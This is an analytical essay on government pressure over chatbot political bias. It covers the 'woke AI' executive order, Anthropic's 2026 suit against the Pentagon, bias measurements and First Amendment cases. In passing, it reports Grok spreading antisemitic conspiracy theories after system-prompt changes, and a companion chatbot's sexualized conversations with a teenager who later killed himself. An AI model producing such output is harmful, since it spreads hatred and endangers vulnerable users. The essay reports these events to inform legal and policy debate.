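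Suppose the Labor Department buys a chatbot to answer questions on its website about overtime and unemployment benefits. The contract bars the chatbot from taking a position on whether systemic racism explains differences in pay. The vendor complies by adding a sentence to the system prompt for that website, without changing its public chatbot. This contract term defines what the department is buying. Visitors will reasonably take the answers as the department's own, and the department has the right to decide what it tells them.

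Now suppose an official threatens to cancel the contract unless the vendor's public chatbot also stops calling systemic racism a cause of pay gaps. The department gains nothing as a customer, since the website works as before. The official is using the contract to control speech outside it, and the vendor would have a strong case.

The order can be read either way, because "developed in accordance with" refers to how a company makes a model as well as to what an agency does with it. If a company trains a single model for all its customers, retraining it for the government changes everyone's answers. The company could usually avoid this by giving the government a separate system prompt or a separately adjusted version. The organizations in the 2013 case had no equivalent option, because a group that professes a belief to the government can't credibly disown it elsewhere. Vought's guidance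 is compatible with a separate version, since it lists customizable instructions among the controls that agencies may examine. If agencies accept that solution, the order is probably lawful in most cases. An agency that insisted on retraining the public model instead would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

In a Washington Post report republished by Jewish World Review, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, made a common complaint about the order, that it rules out some left-leaning viewpoints and no right-leaning ones. He is right about the text, but a government agency may favor a viewpoint when it chooses its own words. The one-sidedness becomes a serious constitutional problem once the order affects what a company says to other people. Jain also said that a challenge would depend on how the government carried out the order.

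### Critics and defenders

*Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that the order is unlikely to change the market or conflict with the First Amendment because it does not directly regulate how companies produce or use language models. This reasoning is too quick, because the pledge in the 2013 case didn't directly regulate anyone either, and every organization was free to refuse the money. R Street is more convincing when it objects that terms such as "bias" have no formal definition, which leaves this administration and later ones wide leeway to interpret them.

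Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, made the opposite mistake. In a letter quoted in *Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*, he urged AI companies to fight the order because it would create "significant financial incentives" to avoid speech that upset the administration. But every government contract specification creates a financial incentive, including the harmless one on the Labor Department's website. Markey would have to show that the order's incentive also affects a company's other products.

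The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) predicts that companies will have to conform to the administration's ideology, despite the order's wording about neutrality. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes a "largely undefined" ideological filter. Vought's guidance, issued months after the Brennan Center's analysis, made that prediction less likely to come true, at least on paper, because a vendor can satisfy most of it with documents that large developers already publish. But the guidance didn't supply the missing definitions. If an agency used its discretion to get a better answer about Trump, Lakier's objection to the Missouri letters would apply here too: an official may not use even a legitimate power for that purpose.

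Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates two questions that these critics tend to treat as one. In a Lawfare article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), he asks whether the order is a constitutional use of the purchasing power or violates the First Amendment, and then considers its principles regardless of the legal answer. This distinction is useful for understanding R Street, which thinks the order is probably lawful but still dislikes it because the administration had said that government should stay out of decisions about speech.

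### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 a federal court considered a much harsher use of purchasing power. Jung traces the dispute to a July 2025 contract in which the Defense Department hired Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. The contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use models without such limits and banned models with "ideological 'tuning'". In late February he threatened to cut ties unless Anthropic allowed its models to be used for "all lawful purposes", and the company refused.

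Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* points out that, so far, this was an ordinary disagreement between a buyer and a seller. The Pentagon could have bought from somebody else. Instead, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, called the company "woke" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences. The Defense Department labeled it a "supply chain risk", a designation the government had never applied to an American company. The designation barred defense contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

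Anthropic sued on March 9, 2026. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction that blocked the designation and stopped several agencies from ending their contracts. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), she found that the government had acted to punish Anthropic, not to protect national security. She called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The administration appealed. In June the case was still before the trial court, where the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported Anthropic's request for judgment without a trial. The libertarian Cato Institute joined them.

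Lin's decision is consistent with *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), in which a Kansas trash hauler claimed that he had lost his county contract for criticizing the county's board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation, though judges must also weigh the government's interests as a customer. The government therefore can't defend retaliation just by saying that it is choosing what to buy.

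Still, the injunction is of limited help to someone challenging the order. Lin protected Anthropic's public statements about the government's contracting position, and she did not have to decide whether Claude's answers about politics are protected. Hegseth's main demand concerned how the military could use the model. The ruling would be valuable to a company that lost its contracts because its public chatbot insulted the president, but much less useful to one whose chatbot broke a neutrality term on an agency's own website.

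Masnick responded to the designation within days, in Techdirt's *AI Bros Wanted Trump*. He argued that Anthropic posed no underlying risk and that Hegseth had turned "a simple contract dispute into an attempted corporate death sentence". He also noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek would now face fewer restrictions in military contracting than Anthropic. He contrasted all this with a simple decision to part ways, so he seems to accept that the government may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. That position is more careful than the aside about "woke" AI. He made no First Amendment argument in the post, and instead complained that nobody can plan a business when the rules depend on a leader's moods and grudges.

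He returned to the subject in June 2026, mostly to mock investors who had supported Trump. In *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, he described how new export controls had led Anthropic to shut off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and how some of the investors who had accused Biden of planning similar measures now defended Trump. Two weeks later, in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, he concluded that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had cared more about access to the president than about policy. Neither post is about political bias, and the government justified the export controls on national security grounds. But the posts help explain why a vendor might give way over a chatbot's politics even if its contract didn't require it to, since the same administration can also delay the vendor's next model.

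## Whether a chatbot can be neutral and whether its answers are protected speech

Masnick thinks no developer could keep political bias out of a chatbot, whereas Bailey and Trump both treated it as something a developer puts in and could leave out. In a discussion of the Missouri letters with Whitelaw, Masnick said that a neutral answer is impossible and that each change meant to remove one bias introduces another. The case against both government actions also depends on a second premise, that a chatbot's answers are the developer's editorial choices and therefore protected speech. The two premises are in tension, because the less a developer controls the answers, the harder it is to call them the developer's speech.

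### How bias gets into a model

Masnick finds bias in a model's training data, its weights, its system prompt and the way a company sets up the whole system.

A language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. If most of the text about a senator is hostile, the model becomes more likely to use hostile words in answers about that senator. A developer can add or drop sources, but nobody can say what mix of newspapers, forum posts and government websites would be neutral.

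The developer then adjusts the weights by rewarding the answers it prefers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some traits the company rewards. For example, readers should not be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal, and it should respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Anthropic wants balance, but its staff have to decide which positions to balance and where the middle is.

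The system prompt is easier to change because the company can rewrite it without retraining the model. A search tool can add its own bias, since its ranking affects what the model reads before answering.

Masnick cites the MechaHitler episode as an example of a correction gone wrong. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke" after it criticized Trump and right-wing extremism, and in early July 2025 he announced an improved version. Outsiders could see what had changed because xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts after an earlier episode in which it kept bringing up "white genocide". Masnick described the changes in Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X*. Two new lines told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Grok was soon spreading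 conspiracy theories about Jews. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness and eventually took the chatbot offline.

Masnick wrote only that the two lines "likely contributed". He was right to be careful, because the published prompts don't show whether xAI had also changed the model's weights. The incident is good evidence that whoever controls a chatbot can quickly change its politics for everyone who uses it. It is weaker evidence that every correction creates a new bias, since Musk seems to have wanted answers closer to his own opinions rather than neutral ones.

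Masnick worries most about control. He wants people to know that every chatbot is biased, and he considers a subtle slant riskier than an obvious one like MechaHitler. He would let users choose their own values, sources and filters, as he had proposed for social media in *Protocols, Not Platforms*. This wouldn't remove bias, and some people would no doubt choose a chatbot that confirms their prejudices, but they would be choosing it themselves. Trump's order allows partisan answers when the user asks for them, so it would permit at least some of what Masnick proposes.

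He also told Whitelaw that Grok's antisemitic output was "still free speech" and that a Democratic attorney general could not respond to it with threatening letters. He found the output horrific, so he was at least applying his rule consistently. He was talking about American law and noted that European officials might act under their own laws.

### What the measurements show

Two of the largest developers have tried to measure political slant. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking then scored the answers of several OpenAI models, including its own, from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Faults included stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and amplifying the user's anger.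 The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, up to one in a hundred of those could be biased under this estimate.

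Anthropic tested chatbots with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The small differences mean little, because Anthropic gave Claude a system prompt asking it to be even-handed but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports similar scores for newer Claude models, with 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

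Grok scored 96% four months after the MechaHitler incident. xAI may have fixed the problem by then, but if it hadn't, the test might have missed it, because the test compares the treatment of opposing positions in American politics and does not measure antisemitism.

Llama's low score partly depends on which model is grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the company had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, and that GPT-5's grades for even-handedness differed most from Claude's on Llama. Given the same instructions, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers in which one only said the issue was complex and did not do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

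Independent researchers have also found slant, though their results depend on the test method. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on economic and social axes, in 14 languages. Its 300 configurations varied features such as the instructions, answer format and option order. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average, but their positions shifted considerably with the instructions, language and format. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one country in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%.

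These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Masnick's claim, that every correction swaps one bias for another of the same size. Some models treat opposing sides much more equally than others, and OpenAI reduced its models' bias scores from one generation to the next. But nobody has measured how far a model is from perfect neutrality, because people don't agree on what that is. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, and Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. Even-handedness can also conflict with accuracy, because a chatbot that defends a true claim and a false one equally well is even-handed but misleads people.

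Masnick's argument depends only on the weaker claim that perfect neutrality is impossible. An official who demands neutrality then has to choose among several reasonable definitions, and will be tempted to pick the one that suits his side. The constitutional objection doesn't depend on even that claim, since a newspaper may be as slanted as it likes. The impossibility of neutrality could also help someone like Bailey, because if no chatbot can be neutral, a company that advertises a neutral one is making a false claim about its product.

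### Whether the answers are the developer's speech

The best authority for treating a chatbot's answers as protected speech is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Texas had barred large social-media platforms from removing, demoting or labeling posts because of their viewpoint. The justices sent the case back, along with one about a Florida law, because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained how the First Amendment applies to feeds such as Facebook's, saying that a platform makes editorial choices when it ranks or removes posts under its own standards, as a newspaper does when it decides what to print. Texas wanted to correct what its politicians saw as bias against conservatives, but the majority said a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

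If a chatbot's answers count as the developer's speech, that principle defeats most of Bailey's case. The platforms in *Moody* only arranged other people's posts, whereas an AI company's system composes the text under rules the company wrote. FIRE compares AI engineers and users with writers, directors and journalists, and warns that if AI output weren't protected, officials could dictate answers instead of applying pressure. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI outputs are expressive and that fear of them resembles earlier panics about new media.

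However, Facebook's standards describe kinds of posts that people at the company decided to disfavor, whereas there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI decided ChatGPT should rank Trump last on antisemitism. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, raised this difficulty in a separate opinion. If people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. She asked whether any human being has chosen to exclude a particular view if people instead tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes that Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch also asked whether AI decisions that even programmers don't understand are as expressive as human ones. Four of the nine justices have therefore raised the question without answering it.

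The problem is worse because, as Masnick points out, a chatbot's answers vary. If ChatGPT ranks Trump last on Monday and first on Tuesday, neither ranking looks like OpenAI's decision. If accused of fraud, OpenAI would want to say that it never designed the ranking, but saying so would weaken any claim that the ranking was an editorial choice.

The company could reply that it chose the process, if not each answer. Answers vary because the software usually picks each word partly at random from a set of likely ones, and the developer sets how much randomness to allow. The majority in *Moody* relied on an earlier case about a Boston parade, whose organizers admitted nearly everyone and had no particular message but could still exclude a group they disagreed with. Similarly, an AI company might have no opinion about the presidents and still be entitled to decide how its chatbot handles the question.

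To change a chatbot's answers, officials also have to pressure the people who run it. Bailey could get a different ranking only if someone at OpenAI retrained the model, wrote a new instruction or blocked the question. In each case, a person would be deciding what the chatbot tells people in order to please an official. This argument is enough to support Masnick's case against the Missouri letters, even if a court decided that an answer nobody planned is not the company's speech.

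### Garcia and the rights of users

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered whether a chatbot's output is protected speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after months of sexualized conversations with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued the developer. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. According to the National Constitution Center, the mother replied that output is not speech unless it reflects a human intent to communicate, and cited a case in which a court had denied free-speech rights to a talking cat. Conway let most of the claims proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

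FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says the ruling missed the mark. But Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately calls the decision a "punt". The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

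A Georgia judge also left the question open in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided the same month. A radio host had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because the host could not prove the level of fault that the First Amendment requires public figures to show. She applied that standard without deciding whether the output was OpenAI's speech.

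Conway did accept that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive what the chatbot produced. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law-review article by Christian Dobson Santiago, argues that courts should start from this right. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request delivery of foreign communist propaganda. The senders were foreign governments with doubtful First Amendment rights, but the recipients had rights of their own. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot to compare presidents has an interest in receiving an answer that officials haven't altered. That interest doesn't depend on whether a machine can speak or would give the same answer twice, so Masnick's point about variation doesn't weaken it.

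Dobson Santiago would still let courts regulate a chatbot's design, such as a company's decision to release a companion for teenagers without age checks. He admits that the line between design and speech is hard to draw, because a chatbot's design largely consists of what it says. The Missouri letters clearly targeted protected speech, since Bailey objected to an opinion about politicians. But users can hardly sue on their own after *Murthy*. Character Technologies asserted its users' rights for them, but a company that had decided to appease an attorney general would have no reason to do so.

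### Models that refuse to criticize certain rulers

In July 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body, published a study of how chatbots handle criticism of governments. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the board put seven questions in English to ten commercial models, including ones from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked, as a user in Australia might, for material such as critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. The models were much more likely to criticize the authorities in places such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in countries that punish criticism, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III but not against Thailand's king.

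An Australian who wants to protest against the Saudi government therefore gets less help than one who wants to protest against her own. The board could not determine why, but suggested that the models had picked up biases from their training data or that companies had weighed legal risks. Only the second explanation involves a company giving way to a government. A model trained on text with little open criticism of the Thai king might refuse even if nobody had threatened the company or chosen that result.

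A separate study, published in *Nature* in May, found that US-built models are vulnerable to foreign influence through text in other languages that governments have shaped. ChatGPT's answer in English was that China is not generally considered a democracy, while its answer in Chinese was that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

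A year after the order, Claude would still write a pamphlet attacking Trump, which is slight evidence that American pressure had not stopped it from criticizing him. But Anthropic had not received a Missouri letter, and a pamphlet written on request is different from a ranking that the chatbot presents as its own judgment. Researchers would need comparable tests from before and after the pressure, and preferably the company's internal messages, to show that officials had changed an answer. Timing alone can mislead. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting Claude's neutrality just as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". The campaign may explain the publicity, but Anthropic says it had been training Claude on such traits since early 2024, more than a year before the order.
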